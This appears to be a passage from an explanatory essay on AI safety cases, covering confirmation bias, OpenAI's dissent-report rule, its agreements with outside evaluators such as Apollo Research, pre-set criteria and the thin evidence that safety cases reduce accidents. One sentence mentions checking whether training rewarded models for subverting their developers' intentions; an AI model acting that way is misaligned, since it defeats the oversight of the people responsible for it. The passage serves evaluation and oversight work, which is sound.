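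People who start with the conclusion that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made. They also report an objection from the AI safety researcher Greenblatt that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

One remedy is to record the arguments against the case. OpenAI's guidelines require a colleague to look for flaws in the case and write a dissent report, and the training team must respond to it, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. This is a good rule, but the dissenter and the reviewers all work for a company that wants the run to go ahead.

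Independent assessors have less to gain than a developer from finding its system safe. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will examine four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz considers the four organisations good choices but says the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

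Criteria fixed in advance make it harder to explain away a bad result. If the braking system's limit is one false alarm per 100,000 km and there are four during shadow operation over that distance, the manufacturer can't easily decide afterwards that four is acceptable. But someone still has to justify the limit, because a team can set a lenient one or copy one from a project with different risks.

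### Whether safety cases improve safety

There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. In a 2011 article on their use in regulation, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, found that most papers on safety cases gave opinions or explained how to write one, without data on whether the method works. Its long use in dangerous industries is some reason to take it seriously, but those industries also have strict rules, inspections and decades of accident reports.

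Comparisons over time are difficult for the same reason. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. It had also moved offshore regulation to a different agency in 1991, so either change could have caused a later fall in accidents.

Researchers could test part of the method more directly by planting flaws in safety cases, much as testers plant faults in programs, and counting how many reviewers find. They could give other reviewers the same evidence without the structured argument and compare the two groups. This experiment would show whether a safety case helps people notice a bad argument, but not whether a company would then delay a release.
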